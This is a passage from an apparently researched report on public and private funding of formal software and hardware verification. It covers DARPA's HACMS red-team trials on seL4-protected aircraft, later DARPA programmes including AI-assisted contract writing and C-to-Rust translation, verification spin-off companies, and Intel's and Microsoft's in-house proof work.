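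The red team again had six weeks and all the source code. Fisher and colleagues report that it could not hack into the quadcopter, but Pike writes that it tried to discover vulnerabilities and "mostly" did not. The team may have found minor flaws that did not give it control, though neither account describes any.

For the next, harder round, the team installed seL4 on the mission computers of both aircraft and added unverified Linux software to the quadcopter to make it more like a real military system. The red team first tried to get in remotely and failed. DARPA then gave it full control of the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. After six weeks, the red team still could not get out of that partition or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air. The camera application stopped working,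 but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

The Little Bird first flew with the new software on 24 July 2015, about 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. On 9 February 2017 it took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, for the final demonstration. During the flight, the mission computer was attacked by hostile camera software and by malware that a maintenance worker had supposedly installed. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter completed its course.

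DARPA says it was "willing to risk the lives" of two test pilots and presents this as a sign of its confidence. The seL4 team's article mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls, and says the Federal Aviation Administration required a pilot on board. The Little Bird had also been flying autonomously for years. The flight was still a serious test of the software in real conditions, but the pilots' presence is weaker evidence of DARPA's confidence than DARPA suggests.

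Hackers at the security conference DEF CON later had a chance to attack the drone in a public challenge, and DARPA reports that they failed too. It does not say how many people took part, how long they had or what the rules allowed, so this result adds little to the evidence from the red team's tests.

### The strength of the evidence

HACMS had no control group, such as a second team given the same time and money to secure the same vehicles with ordinary methods, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers changed its processor, operating system, programming language and communications. Encryption and a memory-safe language might have stopped many of the original attacks even without a verified kernel. Pike, who led Galois's work on the autopilot, draws five lessons from it and says that none requires specialised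 expertise in verification.

The tests that began inside the Linux partition are better evidence for seL4, because encryption and authentication could not have confined the attackers to that partition. But DARPA did not run the same tests on an unverified kernel designed to separate programs.

Six weeks is also a short time. Suppose a red team would need 26 weeks on average to find a way in, and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that it finds nothing in six weeks is:

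e^(−6/26) ≈ 0.79

A vehicle with such a flaw would pass the test about four times out of five. Even if finding the flaw took only six weeks on average, the vehicle would pass 37% of the time. The red team's failure is more impressive because the team had full knowledge of the system and the tests were repeated, although the software changed between them. A hostile government could still spend years looking for flaws in a system it considered important.

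The programme excluded several threats that matter in war, including radio jamming and attacks on the hardware. The seL4 proofs do not cover timing leaks, and the security argument assumes that the encryption is strong. SMACCMPilot was not designed to keep working after a hardware failure, which Pike lists as an unsolved problem. In AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, Fisher describes the systems as "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", which is a weaker claim than the headline. DARPA's case study, however, says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, without mentioning the proofs' assumptions.

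All these technical accounts come from people who managed or worked on the programme. They had an interest in its success but also recorded some of its problems. Rockwell Collins reports difficulties with device drivers, older code and the tool that assembled the software, and its lessons from the Little Bird include sections on build times and debugging. Pike was particularly worried about the assembly tool, and compared wrapping such a tool around verified software to "putting a skyscraper on quicksand". The tool was a standard program with 25,000 lines of unverified C.

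The participants also disagreed about cost. The seL4 team concluded that engineers could now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. Pike thought his methods could make high assurance cheaper, but called this a hypothesis and hoped somebody would test it one day. HACMS did not test it, because DARPA never paid for a conventional version of the same work.

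## How DARPA manages verification programmes and what followed HACMS

DARPA managed HACMS in its usual way. The agency hires programme managers from universities and companies, usually for three to five years, and gives them wide freedom to choose a problem and the contractors to work on it. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives the timetable for TRACTOR, a current programme. Wallach had the idea of replacing the C programming language in December 2022, and by March 2023 DARPA was asking for a starting date. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and research began in June 2025. A manager who joined in spring 2023 for four years would leave less than two years after research began.

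The manager's freedom affects which ideas are funded. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, and found that its managers favoured proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed. A committee that averages reviewers' scores would tend to reject such proposals.

### How DARPA planned HACMS

DARPA presented its plan to possible bidders in February 2012. DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012) allows funding through contracts and cooperative agreements, but not grants. In each of the three 18-month phases, the builders had to hand over their vehicles in month 17, and the red team had to report by the end of month 18. Under the plan, an attack would succeed if the red team ran its own code, made sensors report false values or stopped users from completing their mission.

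DARPA divided HACMS into five areas: military vehicles, operating systems, control systems, integration and the red team. It planned to group the builders into joint teams and not to eliminate any of them between phases. Cooperation made sense because no bidder was likely to have both a military aircraft and a formally verified kernel. The red team was separate from the builders, but Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that it attended their design meetings, so it learned about possible weaknesses early.

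The plan included a military user from the start. DARPA told bidders that securing an important part of a complex vehicle would be more persuasive than securing all of a simple one. This favoured companies such as Boeing, which could supply a real aircraft and might later use the results.

The original idea for HACMS was more ambitious than what it delivered. A software tool would take a specification, a set of safety and security rules, and descriptions of the hardware and its surroundings, and generate both the code and a proof that the code satisfied the specification and rules. HACMS might have failed if it had been held to a fixed technical target, as NASA's SIFT computer was, but the attacks gave DARPA another way to judge the result.

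HACMS also continued through two changes of manager. Its three managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, all later received DARPA's highest award for it, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*. By then Fisher was back at DARPA as head of its software office, and Launchbury was chief scientist at Galois, a HACMS contractor he had founded. These moves kept knowledge of the programme in the field after the managers' terms ended.

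### When this kind of management should work

*Funding Breakthrough Research*, a 2019 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, says the DARPA model fits best when the research serves a definite mission, the technology is young enough for extra effort to bring large improvements, and obstacles keep companies from developing it on their own.

HACMS met these conditions fairly well. The military needed vehicles that resisted attack, and its suppliers had shown little interest in building them with proofs. Researchers had already proved a kernel correct, but using it to protect a helicopter was new. Maintaining a proof meets the conditions much less well, because success means only that an existing guarantee still holds.

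Even where the model fits, most programmes fall short. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that about 70% of them do not meet their metrics, according to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Chief Outlines Unmanned Military Tech Advancements* (2025). He would like managers to cancel their own failing programmes and return the money. A programme that misses its targets is not always a waste, because DARPA sets difficult targets and reuses parts of failed projects.

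DARPA can accept this rate because it has more than 280 programmes and a budget of nearly $5 billion. That is about $18 million a year for each, close to the average for HACMS. A smaller funder would be taking a larger risk. If each programme had an independent 30% chance of meeting its metrics, a funder with two programmes would see both miss about half the time:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

HACMS is therefore a poor guide to what the next verification programme will achieve, because people remember it for its success.

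### CASE and the design of whole systems

By 2017, the year HACMS ended, Richards was presenting a successor, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). In a talk that year, Richards (2017) argued that engineers had good methods for designing reliable, durable systems, but none for making systems resist cyberattacks. DOT&E's *CASE*, a summary from the Pentagon's testing office, describes the goal as tools for designing such resistance into a system from the start. A system should recover from an attack and continue its mission, as an aircraft does when a part fails.

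CASE also kept some of the HACMS researchers working together. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* traces the seL4 group's current DARPA project back through CASE to the group's work on HACMS. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads the current project.

Other programmes took up narrower problems. SafeDocs developed ways to describe data formats precisely and generate safe parsers from the descriptions. DARPA says that about 80% of the entries in a standard public list of software vulnerabilities relate to parsing. Wallach, who works for the agency, says the same share is "arguably" due to parsers written by hand in C and C++. Assured Micropatching dealt with small repairs to existing software, and ARCOS with the evidence needed for certification.

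### PROVERS and AI-written contracts

DARPA (2023) launched PROVERS, short for Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems, to address two of the problems that had discouraged earlier users. The programme aims to let ordinary engineers use formal methods and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. It pairs teams that build tools with teams that have a system to try them on. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the system in the second phase may be classified, in which case the toolmakers need security clearances before they start. Using a classified system makes the test more realistic but could exclude some university researchers.

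One PROVERS contract, for BAE Systems, is worth $6 million, as Joint Forces News' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024) reports. The clearest technical results come from the Collins team, which tried using AI to turn written requirements into component contracts like those in HACMS. Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, tested this on the temperature control of an infant incubator. A simplified requirement might say that the heater must be on when the air is too cold:

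- Assume: temperature < lower limit.
- Guarantee: heater = on.

Another requirement might be that the heater's setting must not change while the temperature is within the desired range. The contract then needs an extra variable that stores the previous setting, so that the current setting can be compared with it.

When the team gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex only the requirements, it worked for more than 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) without completing one contract task. The team then gave it reusable rules for translations like the two above, and a verifier returned any errors for it to repair. This time it took 25 minutes and used 4.9 million tokens, and the example ended up with more than 40 contracts. In a second experiment, Codex repaired the program code in under 20 minutes, and all the formal checks passed.

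The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the demonstration videos use GPT-5.1 without the rules and GPT-5.2 with them. Part of the improvement may come from the newer model. The incubator is also a teaching example from a 2009 handbook, which either model could have seen in training. An engineer still has to compare the contracts with the English requirements.

In May 2026 the team's plans included a version for seL4 and a trial on a system from the engineering company DornerWorks. According to CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Darren Cofer of Collins was due to tell a workshop that July that large technology companies were using formal methods at scale, while barriers remained in defence and aerospace. Tahat and colleagues list barriers such as tools designed for experts and a lack of commercial support. Bosch and other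 companies had made much the same complaints during DEPLOY more than a decade earlier.

### TRACTOR and the problem of old C code

TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, deals with software that nobody is likely to verify line by line. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, unless the programmer marks a section as "unsafe". Its ordinary rules guarantee memory safety, but not that the program does what its users want.

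One of Wallach's examples is a short C program that checks a password. It copies the user's input into a space for eight characters without checking the length. A variable next to that space records whether the password was correct. A long enough input overwrites this variable, and the program then accepts a user who doesn't know the password. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw. An older conversion tool translates code more literally. Its output for another short program was long and full of unsafe sections, so that program gained little from being in Rust.

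Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. That is nearly three times the $362 a line it cost to write seL4 and prove it correct, though rewriting an old system can involve much more testing and certification than a research kernel did. The estimate is still too rough to budget from, but it shows why DARPA wants an automatic method.

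TRACTOR has more competition than HACMS had. Six teams are trying different approaches, some relying mainly on machine learning and others on the theory of programming languages. A group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams, and DARPA may cut those that perform poorly. In *Translating All C to Rust*, DARPA promises public access to the benchmarks. One team, from four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). If all six awards were the same size, they would total $30 million.

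In early 2026 the teams had results only on small test programs, and Wallach thought it was too soon to name a leader. The hardest part may be showing that a translation is faithful. Old programs often have few tests and no specification except the code itself. A good translation should also not reproduce the code's security flaws, so somebody must decide which differences are improvements. AI has made translation much easier, but a team responsible for a working system still needs strong evidence before it will abandon its old code.

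### What the US military has adopted

Congress responded to HACMS in the 2018 defence act. Fisher reports that section 1657(c)(3) directed the Department of Defense to study the programme's methods, but it did not require anyone to use them.

DARPA began a much stronger push in 2025. At a meeting of more than 300 people that June, its deputy director, Rob McHenry, declared "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", and Fisher called the tools "tried-and-true" (DARPA, *Ushering in the new era of cyber resilience*, 2025). But DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* describes the tools as less polished than ordinary ones and as needing more time and effort at the start.

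DARPA is now paying for trials on military systems already in service, through a programme called Capstone. Each project lasts about 24 months, and the military service involved shares the cost. The Air Force went first, with the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, which the Air Force hopes to shorten. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it presented lower technical and cultural barriers. That improves the chance of success but makes the result a weaker guide to harder cases.

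A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, pays toolmakers to work with defence contractors for 18 months. A red team attacks each system before and after the changes, according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. These tests could supply the kind of cost and security data that HACMS did not.

A Senate committee has also ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into use. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, presented a draft in May 2026. It proposes five levels, so that a programme can start with something cheap:

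| Level | What the contractor delivers |
|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's structure |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety |
| 4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Full specifications of what the software does, with proofs of security against defined threats |

Rust could help a contractor reach level 3, while seL4's proofs are closer to level 5. The levels would give buyers a definite requirement to put in a contract, as the Orange Book also tried to do. But the Pentagon was still asking industry how to describe such requirements and how to tell whether the work had succeeded. RATP had answered those questions for itself before it bought line 14.

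There is little evidence of routine use. Shull counts more than 20 successful transitions from DARPA to military purchasing programmes, but doesn't name them or explain what counts as a transition. DARPA names two users of its newer tools, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives, neither of which is part of the military. It also says it has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, though these may have been demonstrations. The Reaper work is better documented, but it is a trial, and Shull's schedule shows the Capstone projects running until 2028.

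### Who pays before and after a programme

seL4 and CompCert were not the only earlier work behind HACMS. The 2012 plan listed six earlier successes as evidence that high assurance had become practical. Two came from Microsoft, and three others were seL4, CompCert and a small program from Germany's Verisoft work. The sixth was the window manager for a Rockwell Collins cockpit display, which used methods that NASA had helped to fund. DARPA chose a good moment to combine these results, but a programme with the same deadlines in 2002 would have had far less to combine.

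DARPA has partly made up for its short programmes by funding the same groups repeatedly. The seL4 group has worked on three DARPA projects since 2012, with Collins as a partner for much of that time. This is a kind of long-term support, but the group has had to promise something new for each project rather than just maintain seL4.

Maintenance will matter more if the push for adoption succeeds. According to Shull, more than 80 military programmes now follow a policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year. Each delivery can change verified code, and the proofs may then need repair. PROVERS may make these repairs cheaper, but after about two years of Capstone money, each military programme will have to fund them itself.

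## Companies that grew out of publicly funded verification

Public programmes leave behind tools and people who know how to use them. Some of those people start companies, whose histories suggest how much customers will pay for verification once the public has paid to invent it.

### Galois and government contracts

Galois, which built the quadcopter's autopilot in HACMS, grew out of a request from the US government. In the late 1990s John Launchbury, a professor at the Oregon Graduate Institute, helped model an encryption chip while consulting for the NSA. According to Galois, a government contact then asked him for a language for specifying encryption algorithms. Launchbury hesitated because he had seen university groups try to produce both a good product and publishable research and end up with neither. He founded Galois in 1999 to do the work outside the university, and its first contract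 was to develop the language, Cryptol.

Galois' *A History of Impact* lists only US public bodies as clients, including DARPA, NASA and the intelligence community. Government Contracts Won, a website that compiles procurement data, puts the company's defence contracts from 2000 to 2020 at $164 million, or about $7.8 million a year. Galois had around 35 employees in 2009. Its *Company Profile* in the business directory Inknowvation lists 150 to 249 employees, no venture capital, and revenue of $15 million to $20 million. That is at most $133,000 per employee, which seems too little for a US research company, so at least one of the headcount and revenue figures is probably out of date.

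Galois also has some private customers. From 2015 it worked with Amazon Web Services on proofs that rerun whenever engineers change a cryptographic library. Launchbury says the process was fully automatic 98% of the time, and recalls federal agencies asking why they weren't using the tools themselves if Amazon was. The private contract helped sell the tools to the government, which had originally paid for Cryptol.

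### AbsInt and TrustInSoft

Reinhard Wilhelm and five students at Saarland University founded AbsInt in 1998. One of its early products, aiT, calculates an upper limit on how long a program can take to run. Makers of safety-critical software need to know this limit because a late flight control command, for example, can be as dangerous as a wrong one. According to AbsInt, engineers used aiT on the flight control software of the Airbus A380 in 2004.

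AbsInt later licensed Astrée and the CompCert compiler from French public institutions, so it avoided most of the cost and risk of inventing them. *AbsInt GmbH*, a listing for the embedded world trade fair, advertises the company's tools as a way to meet standards for aircraft, cars, railways and nuclear plants. AbsInt's *Company profile* lists just over 40 employees and customers from more than 40 countries. The company is still privately held.

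Bosch, which had tried Event-B in the DEPLOY project, has had a worldwide licence for Astrée from AbsInt since spring 2018. Unlike Event-B, Astrée does not require engineers to build a separate model.

TrustInSoft sells similar analysis based on Frama-C. Three researchers from the French atomic energy commission, CEA, founded it in 2013, according to TrustInSoft's *About Company*. The investment firm Idinvest put in $1.2 million, Private Equity Wire's *Idinvest Partners invests USD1.2m in TrustInSoft* reports. The company began with nuclear and aviation customers but now concentrates on cars and consumer electronics. CEA's *Trustinsoft, quality and security for C & C++ software* says that 70% of the company's revenue comes from exports and that its tools protect 57 million devices. CEA also reports savings of 75% on software validation in aviation, but this estimate is not independent because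 CEA licenses a patent to the company. TrustInSoft (2026) was still releasing new versions in April, with AI features that write some of the code needed to run an analysis.

### SCADE and Esterel Technologies

SCADE is a set of tools for designing control software and generating its code. It grew out of Lustre, a language that Paul Caspi of CNRS and the computer scientist Nicolas Halbwachs began developing in the mid-1980s. A Lustre program consists of equations between sequences of values, with one value for each tick of a clock. Berry (2014), in *Esterel et SCADE, de la recherche à l'industrie*, gives the example of a counter:

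Count = 0 → (if Event then pre(Count) + 1 else pre(Count))

The arrow separates the first value from all later ones, and pre(Count) means the value at the previous tick. The first five ticks might look like this:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | false | true | false | true | true |
| Count | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The equation has an exact meaning, which also exposes a detail that a designer might overlook: an event at tick 0 would not count.

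Control engineers already drew diagrams of connected blocks, and SCADE lets them write the same equations in that form. A code generator then turns the diagram into a program. Berry, who created the related language Esterel, explains that Lustre is simple enough for its code generator to be certifiable, which makes it much quicker to recertify software after a change. Customers can also use a tool from Prover Technology within SCADE to prove properties of a design, but they can benefit from the code generator without proving anything.

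The route to market was long. Two of Caspi's colleagues moved to Merlin-Gerin, an electrical equipment maker, and developed a tool called SAGA. The software company Verilog combined SAGA with ideas from an in-house tool at the aircraft maker Aérospatiale to create SCADE, which Airbus used on the A340-600 and the A380. Telelogic, a company focused on telecoms, later acquired SCADE, and development and sales stagnated until Esterel Technologies bought it in 2003.

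Esterel Technologies originally wanted to sell Berry's language to chip designers. Its shareholders included its managers, Intel and an investment arm of the public institute Inria. Berry recalls that the company's first meeting was about how it would fail, and when. Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics were using the language in production by 2008, but the company shut down its whole chip business in 2009, after the banking crisis. SCADE later became established in its own market.

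In 2012 the engineering software company Ansys agreed to buy Esterel Technologies for about €42 million. Esterel had about 80 employees, 230 customers and €15 million in annual revenue (Ansys 2012). The final price was $58.2 million, including $13.1 million of cash that Esterel held, according to Ansys' annual report. The business itself therefore cost about $45 million, or roughly 2.4 times its annual revenue. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, completed its purchase of Ansys in July 2025 (Synopsys 2025) and was still selling SCADE in March 2026 (Synopsys 2026).

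### SPARK and the railway specialists

Praxis, which built Tokeneer for the NSA, later became part of the engineering group Altran. AdaCore, which now sells the SPARK tools, grew out of a compiler project at New York University that the US Air Force funded in the early 1990s. It also sells compilers and support for the Ada language, so it does not depend on proof tools alone for revenue.

ClearSy and Prover Technology, which both worked for the Paris operator RATP, sell engineering services as well as tools. They get repeat business because each new line or change to a line needs another safety check.

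### Open Kernel Labs and the Qualcomm licence

Open Kernel Labs (OK Labs) had the widest deployment of any company in this group and one of the worst outcomes. Gernot Heiser, the founder of the seL4 group, helped start the company in 2006 and has written a detailed account of what went wrong. His account is hostile to the chief executive, who had pushed him out, and gives only one side of their disputes.

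The story involves three kernels, which people often confuse:

- **L4** was an open-source microkernel from Karlsruhe that NICTA had adapted for small devices. Nobody had proved it correct.
- **The OKL4 Microvisor** was a commercial product that OK Labs wrote from scratch. It was also unverified.
- **seL4** was the kernel that NICTA wrote and proved correct.

In May 2004 the chip maker Qualcomm called Heiser about L4. *OK Labs Story (1)* (Heiser, 2014) explains that Qualcomm needed a kernel that could keep parts of its phone software apart. NICTA's team taught Qualcomm's engineers a three-day course that August, and by February 2005 Qualcomm had decided to use L4 in its products. *Giving it away* (Heiser, 2012) says that the consulting income grew until it threatened NICTA's tax-free status, which was one reason to move the work into a company.

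When CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, defended the closure of the seL4 group in the Senate, he also said the technology had gone to Qualcomm for a one-time fee, but added "don't hold me to that". Heiser pointed out on microkerneldude that Marshall was confusing L4 with seL4. According to Heiser, Qualcomm used L4 under its free licence and paid OK Labs for consulting, so it owed no royalties. Heiser (2014) writes in *OK Labs Story (5)* that the two companies did discuss a one-time licence for the Microvisor, but the talks failed after OK Labs asked for nearly six times what it hoped to get. He also thinks Qualcomm would almost certainly not have adopted L4 if it hadn't been open source.

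General Dynamics, the US defence company that later bought OK Labs, says the kernel ran on more than 2 billion devices. This shows that a publicly funded kernel could succeed commercially, but those devices ran unverified code, so it is not a success for formal verification.

OK Labs depended on Qualcomm for most of its revenue and had to renegotiate the contract every year. In 2009 it announced a $7.6 million funding round, including a $1 million option, from two venture capital firms and the software company Citrix (Open Kernel Labs, 2009). Heiser thinks raising the money was a mistake because the company had steady revenue and no clear product plan. The company then spent millions of dollars on software for cheap smartphones but found no market for it. Heiser (2014), in *OK Labs Story (9)*, reports that the company's only royalty deals came from the car industry and from security products,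 at least one of which was used by a NATO country's military.

NICTA had licensed seL4 exclusively to OK Labs in return for shares, and OK Labs later acquired all the rights. But when investors put the company up for sale, they did not mention seL4 by name in their presentation to buyers. General Dynamics bought OK Labs in August 2012 for roughly what the investors had put in, and common shareholders received nothing. If NICTA's shares were common shares, it earned nothing from them. General Dynamics had said it would expand the Australian engineering team, but it closed the Sydney office in February 2014.

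The sale had some benefits. General Dynamics joined NICTA in releasing seL4 as open source in July 2014 (General Dynamics, 2014). *RIP Open Kernel Labs, Welcome Cog Systems* (Heiser, 2014) reports that the Sydney engineers founded Cog Systems, which obtained a licence to resell the Microvisor. Cog later put its software on an HTC smartphone and says the US Department of Defense bought some of the first units. A US company of the same name was still selling secure devices to governments after 2021.

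*OK Labs Story Epilogue* (Heiser, 2014) estimates that it takes about five years to get well established with even one customer. Adopting a new kernel means redesigning the most critical part of a product, so customers will test it on less important products first. Investors who want a quick sale of the company are badly suited to such a business.

### Proofcraft, Hensoldt Cyber and CertiK

The verification specialists who left CSIRO in 2021 founded Proofcraft. The company did not have the exclusive rights to seL4 that OK Labs had held, because seL4 was open source by then. Proofcraft sells its expertise in the proofs, which is harder for a competitor to copy than the code.

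Hensoldt Cyber, part of a German defence electronics group, funded seL4's RISC-V proof. It paid Data61's main security groups about A$3 million over three years. This was private money, but the parent company sells largely to armed forces. The Canberra company Penten also uses seL4, in communication devices for the Australian Army.

CertiK, which grew out of Yale's CertiKOS kernel, changed its business more than the other companies did and now mainly audits blockchain code. The move makes commercial sense because a blockchain program can be short, control a lot of money and be hard to fix after release. But an audit may rely on expert review and testing without proving the whole program correct, so CertiK's growth is weak evidence of demand for verified kernels.

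### Why some companies survived

| Company | Founded | Main source of income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galois | 1999 | US government research | Independent |
| AbsInt | 1998 | Tools for regulated industries | Independent |
| TrustInSoft | 2013 | Code analysis, now mainly for cars and electronics | Still trading in 2026 |
| Esterel Technologies | By 2001 | Tools for certified software | Bought in 2012; SCADE still on sale |
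| ClearSy | 2001 | Railway tools and services | Still maintains Atelier B |
| OK Labs | 2006 | Consulting for Qualcomm | Sold in 2012; Sydney office closed in 2014 |

Esterel Technologies offers the best comparison because it sold two products based on related ideas. SCADE reduced the work aircraft makers had to do to satisfy a certification authority. The company also sold to chip makers, who had no such obligation, but stopped when money became tight. Berry observes that cautious customers will buy medicine once they know they are ill, but not prevention. A certification rule gives them a reason to pay for prevention.

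The comparison is imperfect because chip designers also had to learn a new language to use Esterel, whereas control engineers could keep their diagrams. SCADE also stagnated under Telelogic even though the same certification rules applied, so a rule isn't enough when the owner neglects the product. TrustInSoft's move into consumer electronics suggests that some customers will pay without a certification rule.

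Most of the surviving companies also sell something broader than proof. AbsInt sells timing analysis, AdaCore sells compilers, and Galois sells research. OK Labs also sold a broader product but still failed. Its failure is weak evidence about demand for proof, because the company owned a proved kernel for about two years and hardly tried to sell it.

Survivorship bias affects all these conclusions. A successful company keeps its website and publishes its history, while a small one that closes after two years may leave no trace. If ten companies had built tools for certified software and eight had closed unnoticed, the remaining two would still make certification look like a reliable business. Even OK Labs is well documented mainly because one of its founders wrote about it at length.

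### How much still comes from public buyers

Most of these companies are privately held and publish few accounts, so a total can't be calculated. Galois is the clearest case, since its client list suggests the US government provides most of its income. ClearSy and Prover depend heavily on railways, where the final customer is usually a public operator, even if a private supplier pays them.

AbsInt, TrustInSoft and the owners of SCADE sell mainly to manufacturers. Some of those manufacturers also build military equipment, so part of the tool companies' income comes indirectly from defence budgets. For civil aircraft, the state contributes mainly by requiring certification, and the manufacturer pays for the tools and passes the cost on to airlines.

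## Verification that companies paid for themselves

Most customers of the verification spin-offs had to satisfy a regulator or a public buyer. Intel, Microsoft and Amazon verified some of their own products without having to satisfy either, and mostly with their own money. These cases are the strongest evidence against the idea that verification depends on public funding.

### Intel and the Pentium division error

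In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The chip used a lookup table to work out each digit of an answer, and five entries in the table were wrong. As a result, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division, but a public outcry forced it to offer everyone a replacement. It set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

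Intel's management said "don't ever let this happen again", according to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), a blog post from the design software company Cadence. In 1996 Intel began proving properties of its floating-point circuits, which do arithmetic on numbers with fractions.

Testing could never have covered all the cases. An instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, and a processor trying one per cycle at 2.66 GHz would need about 10³¹ years. Intel's engineers used symbolic simulation instead, which runs a circuit on unknowns rather than on particular values. Take a small circuit that should output 1 when its inputs a and b differ:

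output = (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Testing the circuit takes four runs, one for each combination of inputs. Symbolic simulation runs it once, with a and b left as unknowns, and produces the formula above. A tool then checks that the formula agrees with the specification, a ≠ b, for all values. Engineers could verify most of Intel's circuits in this direct way, but they had to split the proofs for multiplication and division into steps.

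Intel relied more on proof with each generation of processors. On the Pentium Pro, proof was a one-off research project, and on the Pentium 4 the product's own developers took over the work. For the Core i7, Intel made proof the main check on the execution cluster, which carries out more than 2,700 kinds of small internal instructions. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal et al.) reports that the company dropped coverage-driven testing of this part. In such testing, engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs until they have hit nearly all of them. The team kept some simpler tests, and other engineers still simulated the whole chip.

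The proofs took about 20 person-years, as much as seL4's proof tools and correctness proof together. A new Intel processor typically took more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proofs were at most 2% of the total effort. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, they cost $5 million, about 1% of what the Pentium error had cost.

Three bugs in the execution cluster still reached the first chips, the fewest for any part of the processor, and whole-chip tests caught two others that the proofs had missed. Of these five bugs, three came from incorrect specifications and two were in places where the team had not finished the proofs in time.

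Kaivola and colleagues also explain why a modest amount of verification is hard to justify inside a company. If engineers test a design thoroughly first, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit, and an expensive proof finds only a few more. Rockwell Collins had this problem with the AAMP5, which it tested as usual alongside the proofs. Proof saves money only if it replaces tests, and to replace them it has to cover everything they covered.

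Intel kept paying for formal verification. The company has focused on proofs about arithmetic since the Pentium error, according to slides by Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). Their paper, *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), describes full verification of execution clusters as standard practice for virtually all Core processors over two decades. They used the same tools to look for ways a processor might leak secret data, and found some that nobody had known about.

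Intel's deep proofs, which it paid for and kept up as the design changed, are the kind of evidence that would most damage the thesis. But arithmetic is unusually easy to specify, and Intel built on academic research. Its verification system, Forte, grew out of Voss, which Carl-Johan Seger developed at the University of British Columbia before he joined Intel. Voss stores logical formulas in a compact form called binary decision diagrams. Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University published the main method for handling them in 1986, with DARPA's support.

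### Microsoft's driver verifier

Faulty device drivers caused about 85% of reported Windows XP crashes. Other companies wrote many of these drivers, but customers tended to blame Microsoft. Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research started SLAM, a project to check automatically that drivers follow the rules for using Windows. One rule is that a driver must not acquire a lock it already holds. Suppose a driver runs this loop:

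1. Acquire the lock and set old = count.
2. If a request is waiting, release the lock, handle the request and add 1 to count.
3. If count ≠ old, go back to step 1. Otherwise release the lock and stop.

SLAM starts with a model of the driver that ignores all the data. In this model, the driver could acquire the lock, find no request, go back and acquire the lock again, which breaks the rule. SLAM then uses a solver to check whether the real program could do this. It could not, because `count` still equals `old` when there is no request, so the loop ends. SLAM adds the condition `count = old` to its model, searches again and finds no violation. The driver's developer does not have to write any of the proof.

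In 2006, Microsoft released the tool as Static Driver Verifier in its free kit for driver developers. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) reported in *SLAM2* that fewer than 4% of the tool's alarms were false. Its proofs were much shallower than seL4's, because a driver could follow every rule the tool checked and still not work.

The SLAM project combined public and private research. Its idea of modelling a program by a few true-or-false conditions came from work that Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi published in 1997 at Verimag, a French public laboratory. Microsoft's laboratory built Z3, the solver that SLAM later used. One of Z3's two creators, Leonardo de Moura, had built solvers at SRI, the institute that developed PVS.

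The driver kit for the 2024 version of Windows 11 no longer includes the verifier. Microsoft instead recommends CodeQL, which searches code for patterns of known mistakes but does not prove that none remain. Microsoft had an obvious use for verification but stopped paying for it after about 18 years, as public funders have also done.

### Project Everest

Microsoft also shared costs with Inria, a public institute. From 2016, Microsoft researchers worked with Inria, Carnegie Mellon and others on Project Everest, which aimed to build a verified replacement for the software that protects web traffic. The project included miTLS, the protocol implementation that most developers ignored in favour of OpenSSL.

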